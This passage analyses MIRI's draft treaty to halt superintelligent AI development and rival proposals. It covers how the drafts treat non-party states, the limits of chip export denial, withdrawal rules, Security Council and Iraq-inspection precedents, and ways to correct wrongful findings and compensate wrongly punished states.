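MIRI's reason is that ASI would be just as dangerous whoever built it. The notes to both drafts compare one ASI built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They also cite India, Pakistan and Israel, which acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea, which did so after leaving it. This is a good argument for acting against outsiders, but it doesn't show that they have broken a rule.

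A state outside a treaty can accept one of its duties in writing. A treaty rule can also bind outside states if it becomes customary law, which happens once most states follow the rule and believe the law requires them to. The United States, for example, never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but treats much of it as custom. A rule usually takes years to become custom, and a state that objects from the start can often avoid being bound.

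### What the MIRI drafts allow against outsiders

Under Article I, only Parties may own or operate AI chips or chip factories that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. Non-Parties have no duty to obey this rule, so it works mainly through Parties' refusal to sell to them. Article VI.4 sets a presumption of denial for any sale to a non-Party of AI chips or the machines that make them.

Article VI.5 requires parties to get authorisation before selling outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in most smartphones and laptops. The drafts don't make clear whether a chip inside a finished phone counts. If it does, the technical body could cut a country off from ordinary electronics even if its government had no AI programme.

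Article X encourages but doesn't oblige Parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-Party countries. A non-Party hasn't promised to leave its sites visible to satellites, and it can turn inspectors away. Article I requires each Party to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against ASI development by non-Parties. If Brazil stayed out of the treaty, a Party that warned it of planned sabotage might therefore be in breach itself.

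| Measure against a non-Party | Article | What it may not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing AI chips and the machines that make them | VI.4 | Chips the country already has or can make |
| Controlling sales of other advanced chips | VI.5 | Older kinds of chip |
| Gathering intelligence | X.1 | Small or well-hidden clusters |
| Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | XII.2 | Governments willing to bear the cost |
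| Protective Actions | XII.3 | Copies of a model stored elsewhere |

Sanctions and refusals to sell raise few legal problems, because states can largely choose their trading partners, within the limits of trade agreements. Using force needs a separate legal basis, which Article XII probably can't provide.

Neither draft stops outsiders from renting chips in member states. If Brazil stayed out, a Brazilian company could still use a data centre in Texas over the internet, and inspectors there would check its work like anyone else's. If a training run exceeded the limits, the United States would have to stop it. Scher and colleagues mention stricter options, such as banning outsiders from renting chips or from using AI models through online services.

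The burden on non-Parties would depend on how many countries had joined. If only the United States and China had, Article VI.4's presumption against selling AI chips to non-Parties would apply to Japan, Britain and the Netherlands. The treaty would also have no authority over ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. The United States would need to get its allies to join from the start, but none of the fifteen articles explains how a state joins.

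### Giving states a reason to join

A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team lists ways a state outside the treaty could weaken it without building ASI. The state could host a Party's secret project, attract researchers who want to escape the restrictions, or find better training methods that reduce the number of chips anyone needs. Its companies could also undercut competitors that bear the cost of monitoring, and those competitors might then lobby their own governments against joining.

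One proposal is to reward members with access to the coalition's computing clusters, along with technical help for poorer countries. The drafts already let outsiders rent chips, which weakens the offer of access. To make access a reason to join, the coalition would have to give members cheaper or larger allocations, or take some access away from outsiders.

The team acknowledges that monitoring costs could deter small countries. The November draft reduces those costs by making only council members pay the budget, but a small state would still have to find and register its own chips.

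The team also suggests banning imports of AI services from outsiders, which neither draft requires. Scholefield and colleagues describe a stronger proposal by Robert Trager and others, in which an international organisation would certify countries that meet its safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones to keep their certificates. If the United States and China both took part, countries that stayed out would lose access to two of the largest markets.

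Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of benefits the most promising incentives, and they mention joint research laboratories, such as TAISC's, as another way to attract members. Their list of provisions for the conditional treaty includes none of these. The treaty would therefore rely heavily on states' fear of AI, even though its authors think it needs both the United States and China to work. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* concedes that persuading China and others to accept and enforce it would be a major challenge.

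Miotti's compute-cap draft gives states even less reason to join. Article VII promises to spread the benefits of safe AI "globally", so outsiders would share them too. The draft has no article on non-Parties and doesn't ban selling them chips, though Article II.1 would stop Parties from transferring models above 10^24 FLOP. The duty to report suspected developers to the Security Council has no geographical limit, so a Party could report a project in a country that never joined.

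PauseAI argues that countries will not give up a competitive advantage for long unless others do the same, so it proposes a treaty that every UN member would sign. Such a treaty would leave hardly any outsiders, but the proposal gives the first members no plan for dealing with states that hesitate. Neither *A Narrow Path* nor TAISC has a known rule on outsiders.

A proposal that eva b posted on the forum LessWrong would add a separate agreement to a treaty like MIRI's, for a coalition that starts small. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of outsiders' AI services. Penalties would then escalate to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. This fixed order gives outsiders a clearer warning than Article XII, which normally puts measures such as sanctions and visa bans before force but does not rank them. But a small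 coalition could hardly isolate a large economy, so the plan depends on who joins first.

Signatories may need to go beyond sanctions and use military force if a country is determined to press ahead, according to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Binding everyone through the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose duties on states that never signed a treaty, because every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. In April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel had to comply even though they had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

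A UN Security Council resolution on AI, modelled on Resolution 1540, could require every state to register large chip clusters and outlaw private training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Resolution 1540 would be a useful model for controlling companies and criminal groups but a weaker one for controlling governments, because it doesn't forbid states to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons themselves. Several countries also objected to the Council acting as a world legislature, and they would probably object again.

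The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. It ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and required other states to impose sanctions. North Korea's duty under the resolution came from the UN Charter, so it applied whether or not the country had validly left the NPT.

MIRI's notes cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for using Protective Actions against a state that has left, but the resolution supports only part of that claim. The Security Council imposed sanctions by a collective decision and did not authorise force, while Article XII would let one Party bomb a former member on its own judgement.

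Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so if Russia stayed outside the treaty, it could block both a general ban and sanctions against itself. Support can also fade after a resolution passes. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although the sanctions remained in force. The best time to seek a resolution would be when the treaty was signed, before any permanent member had an accused ally to protect.

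### How far chip denial works

American export controls on China are the closest thing to a test of Article VI.4. The United States began broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers but have not kept them below the limits in the MIRI drafts. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the early rules. That run used three times as many FLOP as the drafts allow.

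Even a much stricter American plan would have allowed such runs. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited most countries to about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027. At 40% of top speed, that many chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

The United States has also reversed its policy on chip exports to China. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and agreed to let them resume in July. In December, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200. A treaty would make such reversals harder, but the technical body could still approve exceptions to the presumption of denial, and companies would press for them.

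Nuclear suppliers faced similar pressure. After India's nuclear test in 1974, several countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control exports that could help others build a bomb. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, even though India had nuclear weapons and still had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that stays outside a treaty may only have to wait for a similar exemption if it is a valuable ally or customer.

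Chinese companies have also used chips they were not allowed to import, by renting remote access to them in other countries. The United States introduced a rule on such access in November 2026, and it is too early to judge its effect.

The MIRI drafts leave a similar gap, because one state outside the treaty could rent chips from another without any inspector watching. A treaty could narrow this gap by setting rental conditions on every chip a Party sells.

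The MIRI team expects outsiders' stocks to shrink as chips wear out, but this could take a long time. Suppose an outsider starts with 100,000 H100s, can't replace them, and loses a fifth of those remaining each year (an invented rate). The last column again assumes the chips run at 40% of top speed.

| Years without new chips | H100s left | Time to train a model with 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 7 hours |
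| 5 | 33,000 | 21 hours |
| 10 | 11,000 | 2.7 days |
| 20 | 1,150 | 25 days |

Meanwhile, better training methods would make each of an outsider's remaining chips more useful. Denying it chips would therefore do much more to keep it away from the frontier, where developers use hundreds of thousands of chips, than to keep its training runs below 10^24 FLOP.

China is also an unusually hard case because it has its own chip industry, a huge market and, by MIRI's estimate, at least 100,000 smuggled H100s. Under the November draft it would help enforce the controls, and few of the countries still outside the treaty could resist the United States and China together. Denial would probably work better against most countries than it has against China.

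### An American data centre in the Gulf

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. Each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so either company's full allocation could pass 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours.

If the Emirates stays outside the treaty and an American company owns a data centre there, Article VI.4 would presumably stop the company from shipping in more chips, because it covers transfers as well as sales. The chips already there are a harder problem. Article V requires each Party to declare the clusters "within their jurisdiction". If that means territory, no Party has to declare the data centre. If it includes American companies abroad, the United States has to, but inspectors would still need Emirati permission to enter.

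The training ban is a little clearer. The United States may not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits, and the most natural reading of that phrase includes a company incorporated in Delaware. If such a company carried out an oversized run in Abu Dhabi, the United States could be in breach even though the Emirates had done nothing unlawful.

The company could avoid American control by selling the site to a local firm before the treaty took effect, or the Emirati government could seize it. A treaty could address both risks in advance by requiring companies from Party states to bring their chips home unless the host country accepted inspections in writing. The Emirates would have good reason to accept, since it depends on American companies for new chips and on the United States for much of its defence.

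### Taiwan

The Parties cannot treat Taiwan as an ordinary outsider, because Article VI.4 would then create a presumption against selling it the machines its chip factories need, and the Parties would be cutting off their own supply of AI chips.

The notes to both MIRI drafts suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, whose inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States. The arrangement dates from the early 1970s, when Taiwan lost its place at the UN and the IAEA. It survived a serious test in 1988, when a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA revealed secret work on nuclear weapons and American pressure led Taiwan to shut down the reactor involved. This suggests that a government outside a treaty can be held to its rules, but that this may depend on a powerful ally with leverage over that government.

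The November draft would make this harder to repeat for AI. An inspector representing China would have to approve, in person, any training run in Taiwan above 10^22 FLOP. The technical body would also have to give Beijing everything it learned from monitoring Taiwan's chip factories. Taipei would be very reluctant to accept either rule. The September draft would be easier for Taipei to accept, since an international agency would do the monitoring and normally keep information about declared training runs confidential.

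Beijing might object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as separate. It could argue that its own membership already covered the island and claim the right to declare Taiwanese sites itself. The drafters could avoid the dispute by listing "facilities" instead of states in a side agreement and letting only third-country inspectors visit them.

### Countries with chip factories and groups beyond a government's control

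According to the MIRI team, no outsider could produce state-of-the-art chips if China, the United States and their close allies were all in the treaty. That is plausible, since the Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and China still has no equivalent. But the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips with older machines by 2023. Controls can also fail inside the supply chain. In 2024 researchers found a processor made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, which TSMC was not allowed to supply.

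A country can also exceed the limits with slow chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that a non-Party makes 10,000 AI chips a month, each a tenth as fast as an H100. After a year it would have the equivalent of 12,000 H100s. If it could link them efficiently, which is difficult with so many slow chips, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half days. At 300 watts each, the chips would draw 36 megawatts, so satellites would probably find the site. Other countries would know about the project but could not stop it by refusing to sell chips.

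A private group would be harder to find. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, which a rich individual or a large criminal organisation could afford. A group could install them, with its own generators, in a part of Myanmar that the government doesn't control. Power monitoring wouldn't reveal a cluster that small. Myanmar would have no duty to act unless it had joined the treaty, and even then its government couldn't act there.

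Article XII would allow Protective Actions against such a group. A better first step would be to ask Myanmar's government for permission to send in inspectors or police, though its consent would be of little use in territory held by rebels. A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would at least oblige neighbouring countries to stop shipments of chips and fuel. The strongest protection is to check sales before the chips are shipped, so that a manufacturer or dealer doesn't sell 1,000 of them to a buyer who can't explain what they are for.

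Researchers could also move to a state outside the treaty. The MIRI team wants people who do dangerous AI research to risk arrest even if they move to a non-Party state. A Party can lawfully punish its own citizens for what they do abroad, but the host country does not have to extradite them. The team also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work, which would make it more expensive for other governments to hire them.

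### Leaving the treaty

A Party to either MIRI draft may leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording comes from older arms control treaties, and in practice each state judges for itself whether the condition is met. The consequences of leaving are much harsher than under those treaties.

| | MIRI drafts | Compute-cap draft | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
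| Must the state give reasons? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What happens to its equipment? | It gives up its chip clusters and chip-making machines or disables them permanently | No rule | No rule |
| After it has left | Protective Actions still apply | No rule | No rule |

North Korea shows why MIRI added the last two rules. In March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, but it suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The other members never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, and it kept the reactor and spent fuel from which it could extract plutonium for a bomb.

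Under the MIRI drafts, North Korea would have had to give up the equivalent equipment before leaving. It would surely have refused, but refusing would have been a breach while it was still a member, so other countries could have responded months earlier. The compute-cap draft repeats the NPT's weakness, because a state could build a large stock of chips as a member and be free to use all of them six months after giving notice of withdrawal.

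The MIRI drafts set no timetable for removing a departing state's chips during the 12 months after it gives notice. A state with 100,000 H100s could keep them until the last week and perform more than 10^27 FLOP with them by then. Using them for a forbidden run would be a breach, but by then the state might not care. Switching off the largest clusters within days of the notice and removing them later would be safer.

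The November draft also has a problem if a founder leaves. The departing state must either disable its chips permanently or place them under control that the Executive Council approves, and the council decides by consensus. If the United States gave notice, it would remain on the council for another year and could veto any plan for its own chips. To disable them, it would have to destroy hardware worth many billions of dollars when it had decided that its supreme interests were at stake.

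It is doubtful that this is a real right to leave. A former Party would no longer have to accept inspections, submit reports or pay a share of the budget, but according to the notes it would give up its right to AI infrastructure. It could also lose equipment with uses beyond AI, because the equipment to be removed under the drafts includes machines for making "advanced computer chips", a term that covers any chip made at 28 nanometres or finer. South Korea, for example, would have to give up most of its chip industry to leave.

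MIRI accepts this because if one country left to build ASI, its rivals might follow and restart the race. That is a fair reason to make leaving difficult, but that difficulty could also deter countries from joining. A state that joined and then left would have to dismantle its factories, while one that never joined would not have to give up anything. South Korea and Japan, whose cooperation the chip controls need, would have the most to lose from signing.

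Nuclear suppliers have a more limited remedy. In 2009, Security Council Resolution 1887 encouraged countries to sell nuclear equipment only on condition that they could demand it back if the buyer left the NPT. A halt treaty could put the same condition on AI chips and the machines that make them. If South Korea left, it would have to return what it had bought as a member, but could keep the factories it had before joining, under continued inspection.

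## Correcting a wrong finding and ending the penalties

A state that has surrendered its chips or lost a data centre to an air strike may later turn out to have broken no rule. The MIRI drafts have three safeguards against the wrongful use of force. Any Party can complain about the misuse of Protective Actions (Article XI.1), the Executive Council reviews every such action afterwards (Article XII.9), and the action must stop if any of three events occurs (Article XII.7). Neither has a similar safeguard for a state that the council has wrongly punished in milder ways.

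### Review after an attack

A complaint about misuse follows the same timetable as any other accusation, so the attacker has 5 days to explain itself. But only Parties can complain, so if Japan bombed a data centre in a country outside the treaty, that country would need a Party to complain on its behalf.

The council must review the attack even if nobody complains, which is a strength, but it has no deadline for doing so. It can penalise an attack that "was not necessary, proportionate, or properly targeted". This wording doesn't clearly cover the most likely mistake, an attack based on credible evidence that later proves false. Suppose three informants describe a secret training run, Japan destroys the building, and it later emerges that the chips were only running weather forecasts. Japan hit the building it meant to hit, but the drafts don't say whether the council should judge necessity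 by the evidence Japan had or by what was true.

If the council ruled against Japan, it would have few suitable remedies. Article XI.3 lets the council "prevent dangerous AI activities or reprimand" a state, but the measures it lists suit a country that has trained a forbidden model. Taking Japan's chips would not help the country it had bombed, and it is unclear whether the council could order Japan to pay compensation.

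The United States or China could block a ruling against itself under the November draft. Under the September draft, other members could outvote an attacker on the council. The council would also have to report on each action to the Conference of the Parties, so every member state would at least learn the result.

### When force and penalties must end

| Event that ends a Protective Action | Who decides | Problem |
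|---|---|---|
| The forbidden activities have ceased | The coalition (November draft) or the agency (September draft) | Under the November draft, an attacking founder could probably veto the certification |
| The target has verifiably given up or lost its chip clusters or other key assets | Not specified | A state with no hidden chips has none to give up |
| The threat has abated | The attacking state | It may never say so |

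Any one of these events is enough to end an action, so the attacker's right to decide that the threat has passed can only shorten it. The danger is that when the attacker is the United States or China, its own decision may be the only one of these events that works in practice. These rules matter mainly for blockades, long sabotage campaigns and occupations, since an air strike may be over before anyone can certify anything.

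All three ways to end the penalties depend on the accusation being true, since an innocent state cannot stop work it never began. The drafters could fix this by adding a fourth, a certification that the forbidden activities never took place.

Penalties under Article XI.3 come with no procedure for ending them and no conditions a sanctioned state could meet to have them lifted. Paused training runs and halted chip factories, by contrast, can restart once the technical body is satisfied. Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions for ending the whole halt, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If lifting a penalty counts as a "proactive" decision, either founder could keep the penalty in place indefinitely.

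### Iraq's sanctions and missing records

MIRI's notes cite Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions, but their account stops in 1998, before governments acted on a false finding.

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to let inspectors supervise the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), carried out most of these inspections. The sanctions imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait stayed in place during this work.

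MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, explained that the resolution set different conditions for ending different sanctions. The ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once Iraq had met the weapons requirements and a compensation fund existed. The ban on selling Iraq most goods depended on a review every 60 days of "the policies and practices of the government of Iraq", a phrase that could mean almost anything.

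Regular reviews did not end the sanctions on Iraq, because the Security Council had to agree that Iraq had complied and any permanent member could veto that decision. France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions earlier than the United States and Britain did, according to The Conversation's *Iraq weapons inspections*. The Council lifted most of them only in May 2003, after the invasion.

Iraq had made its own position much worse. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq hid two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons from the inspectors, then secretly destroyed them. In 1997 it told the Security Council that this destruction had been "entirely unrecorded". UNMOVIC (2005), the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, concluded that Iraq had eliminated physical evidence essential for verifying what happened to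 its VX, a nerve agent.

Iraq therefore had to prove a negative. Inspectors needed to know how much banned material it had made and destroyed, and both figures were uncertain. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said in March 2003 that even if Iraq could measure the anthrax it had dumped at one site, the result would be open to interpretation, and inspectors would still have to establish how much Iraq had produced.

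A halt treaty could put an innocent state in the same position as Iraq. If chip records were accurate to within 1%, a country with 100,000 chips might be unable to account for 1,000 of them, enough for a forbidden training run. MIRI's ban on scrapping chips without supervision would help honest states, because a destruction certificate is the kind of proof Iraq lacked.

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq gave inspectors a large number of documents. These showed how much Iraq had lied before, so inspectors trusted it less and demanded more. *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (Kerr, 2004) quotes the later American investigation, which found that Iraq came to associate cooperation with "increased scrutiny, prolonged sanctions, and the threat of war". Under an AI treaty, a late confession should bring closer inspection but also a shorter penalty.

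### From the 1998 strikes to the invasion

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, citing its failure to cooperate with inspectors. The inspectors had left just before the strikes, and UN weapons inspections did not resume until November 27, 2002. For almost four years, other governments lacked their best source of information about Iraq's weapons.

Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Security Council on March 7 that inspectors had little difficulty getting into sites. They had found no evidence of the mobile or underground weapons factories that intelligence agencies suspected, but they had found a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that exceeded the range limit. Iraq had destroyed 34 of these missiles under supervision. Blix expected the main remaining questions to take months to resolve.

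According to the United Nations, some Council members insisted that Iraq had acted only because of the threat of force. They were probably right about the threat, since Blix also thought outside pressure might explain the better access. But that was a reason to keep up the pressure and let the inspectors continue their work.

The invasion began 12 days after Blix's report. Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, recalled presenting the inspectors' plan of work on March 19, the day after they had left Iraq and the day the war began. The Council never voted on the plan. UN News' *Outlining disarmament tasks for Iraq, Blix laments lack of time for inspections* reports that Blix told the Council the inspections had not brought "the assurances needed" that Iraq had no forbidden weapons.

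The lack of an end date also mattered legally. In 1990 the Security Council had authorised force to free Kuwait. To justify invading Iraq in 2003, Britain argued that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended this authority, which would lapse once the Council was satisfied that Iraq had met all its obligations. The report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, sets out this argument. An open-ended finding under a halt treaty could similarly be used to justify an attack many years later.

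### What the searchers found

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of about 1,750 people, visited 1,200 suspected weapons sites in 15 months and found no stockpiles, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005). Charles Duelfer, who directed the search, told the committee in October 2004 that he believed no stocks remained, but even with American troops in the country, he could not completely rule out that Iraq had moved some material abroad.

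The war had also made the truth harder to find. Looters had wrecked weapons sites, the insurgency made travel dangerous and Iraqi weapons staff were reluctant to talk. Kerr reports that the searchers were in most ways less able to gather information than the inspectors before them. An air strike on a data centre could likewise destroy the records that would show whether the accusation was true.

American analysts had little "ground truth" and few sources inside Iraq when they made their mistakes, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004). When Iraq moved ordinary military equipment to protect it from attack, the analysts often assumed it was hiding forbidden weapons. A government that feared a Protective Action might likewise move its chips to protect them, and look guilty.

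Iraq had broken the missile limits, and Duelfer reported that senior officials expected the weapons programmes to restart once sanctions ended. A finding that Iraq was in breach would have been correct, but the claim about stockpiles used to justify the war was false. The MIRI drafts could cause the same confusion between one breach and another, because they let the council punish filing a chip register late as harshly as hiding a training run.

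The sanctions helped to prevent rearmament, and Iraq's ability to build a nuclear weapon decayed while they lasted. But the sanctions also took "an enormous toll on Iraqi society", in Duelfer's words. David Kay, who led the search before Duelfer, thought the monitoring the UN planned to continue after sanctions would have detected any large-scale return to forbidden work, though not small-scale cheating. An AI treaty could likewise end penalties once a state had corrected its breach, but keep the extra inspectors for some years longer.

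Blix's request for months of further inspection would be harder to grant in an AI case, because a hidden training run could finish in that time. Iraq's known weapons work was largely frozen while inspectors investigated. A long AI investigation would be equally safe only if the suspect chips were kept off while it ran.

### Courts, compensation and returned chips

Both drafts mention the International Court of Justice in their notes but not in their articles. A sentence in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XI Dispute Resolution* says Parties "are also encouraged" to refer cases to the court. It comes straight after a description of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it may describe that convention rather than MIRI's own treaty. Either way, a note gives the court no jurisdiction.

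The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets its conference and its council ask the court for an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's authorisation (text on the website Lewik). Such opinions are not binding, but they come from judges outside the dispute. The court took about 19 months to give its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. A similar delay would be far too long for deciding whether to stop a training run, but acceptable for deciding who should pay for a mistaken attack.

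Past victims of such attacks have had little success getting compensation. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously declared that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress", but Israel never paid. In 1998 American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan, which officials had linked to chemical weapons on disputed evidence. American courts rejected the owners' claims.

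Compensation can work when someone controls the money. According to The New Arab's *UN Security Council ends Iraq invasion reparations to Kuwait*, a UN commission recovered about $52.4 billion from Iraq for its invasion of Kuwait by taking a share of its oil revenue over three decades. Nobody could take American or Chinese revenue like this, so a halt treaty would do better to collect the money in advance, in a fund that compensates for honest mistakes. Under the November draft, the council members pay the whole budget, so the United States and China would pay for the fund too, which would give them a reason to check their evidence.

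Returning surrendered chips is simpler, provided nobody has destroyed or sold them. But the owner would have lost the use of the chips, which would also have aged. At the rent of $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, losing 10,000 H100s for a year would cost about $175 million, more than half of what the chips cost in 2025. A fair rule would compensate the owner for the lost use and offer a choice between the old chips and new ones with the same computing power.

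### Weighing the two errors

A treaty can fail by punishing an innocent state or by missing a real breach. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, so the right balance depends on how bad each error would be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing ASI. Attacking the site would stop the run but start a war that killed 100,000 people, whether or not the accusation was true. Switching the chips off during an investigation would also stop the run, but would interrupt essential services and do harm equivalent to 100 deaths. A state that counted only expected deaths would divide the deaths from acting by the expected deaths from a real run, and act if the probability that the accusation was true exceeded the result.

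| Chance that ASI kills everyone | Expected deaths from a real run | Probability needed to attack | Probability needed to switch chips off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.6 million | 1.3% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 800,000 | 12.5% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 160,000 | 62.5% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 80,000 | Never justified | 0.1% |

The expected deaths are 8 billion × 0.001 × the chance in the first column. People with very different views of ASI should therefore agree on switching off suspect chips, even on weak evidence, though they disagree about the use of force.

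MIRI's choices make sense near the top of the table. MIRI's authors think catastrophe is the most likely outcome of building ASI, and they write in their notes that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Someone who believes this will accept many false alarms to avoid one missed breach. This helps explain why the drafts let a state attack on "credible" evidence, with a review only afterwards.

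A reader who put the risk at 1% or 2% would want an inspection and a breach finding before any attack, and proof that the accusation was at least more likely true than not. That reader would also let an appeal delay irreversible steps such as destroying chips, and would make penalties expire unless the council renewed them.

However, high estimates of the risk do not justify leaving out compensation or appeals, because both can come after an emergency action without delaying it. The calculation also leaves out the effect of a false finding on other states. If they saw an innocent member bombed, some might leave the treaty or hide chips as insurance, which would increase the danger of ASI. Even someone who holds the estimate at the top of the table should therefore want mistakes corrected quickly and publicly.

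### Exits in the other proposals

The other five proposals have no known penalties for states, so they have no known procedure for reviewing or ending them. Some would still need a way to reverse decisions about developers. Under the conditional treaty, a company would need a way to have its model retested if an institute had wrongly judged it too dangerous. The regulators in *A Narrow Path* could dissolve a company, which would be very hard to undo if they were mistaken. Under the compute-cap draft, the states that negotiate the enforcement agency would also have to write its rules on appeals.

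### What a complete clause would say

The table lists the points that a full clause on correction would need to cover. The time limits are only suggestions.

| Point | MIRI drafts | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of a finding | Any violation allows any penalty | The finding names the breach, and the penalty must fit it |
| Who can complain | Parties | Any state that has suffered an attack or a penalty |
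| Who reviews | The same council | A panel without the accuser, the accused or the attacker |
| Deadline for review | None | 30 days after an attack or a penalty |
| Good-faith mistakes | Not addressed | The panel states whether the accusation was true, separately from whether the attacker acted reasonably |
| What the accused must do | Not specified | Complete a written list of tasks, with a stated margin of error for chip records |
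| End of penalties | No date | They lapse after six months unless inspectors confirm that a listed task remains undone |
| Surrendered chips | No right of return | They stay sealed until appeals end, then go back to a cleared owner |
| Compensation | None | A fund pays for honest mistakes, and the attacker pays for abuse |

The United States and China would probably resist the review panel most, since its rulings could expose their intelligence as well as their mistakes. They might accept a panel that could establish the facts and award money from the fund but could not order penalties against them. Such a panel would not stop a founder determined to attack, but a wrongly accused country could clear its name and rebuild its data centre.
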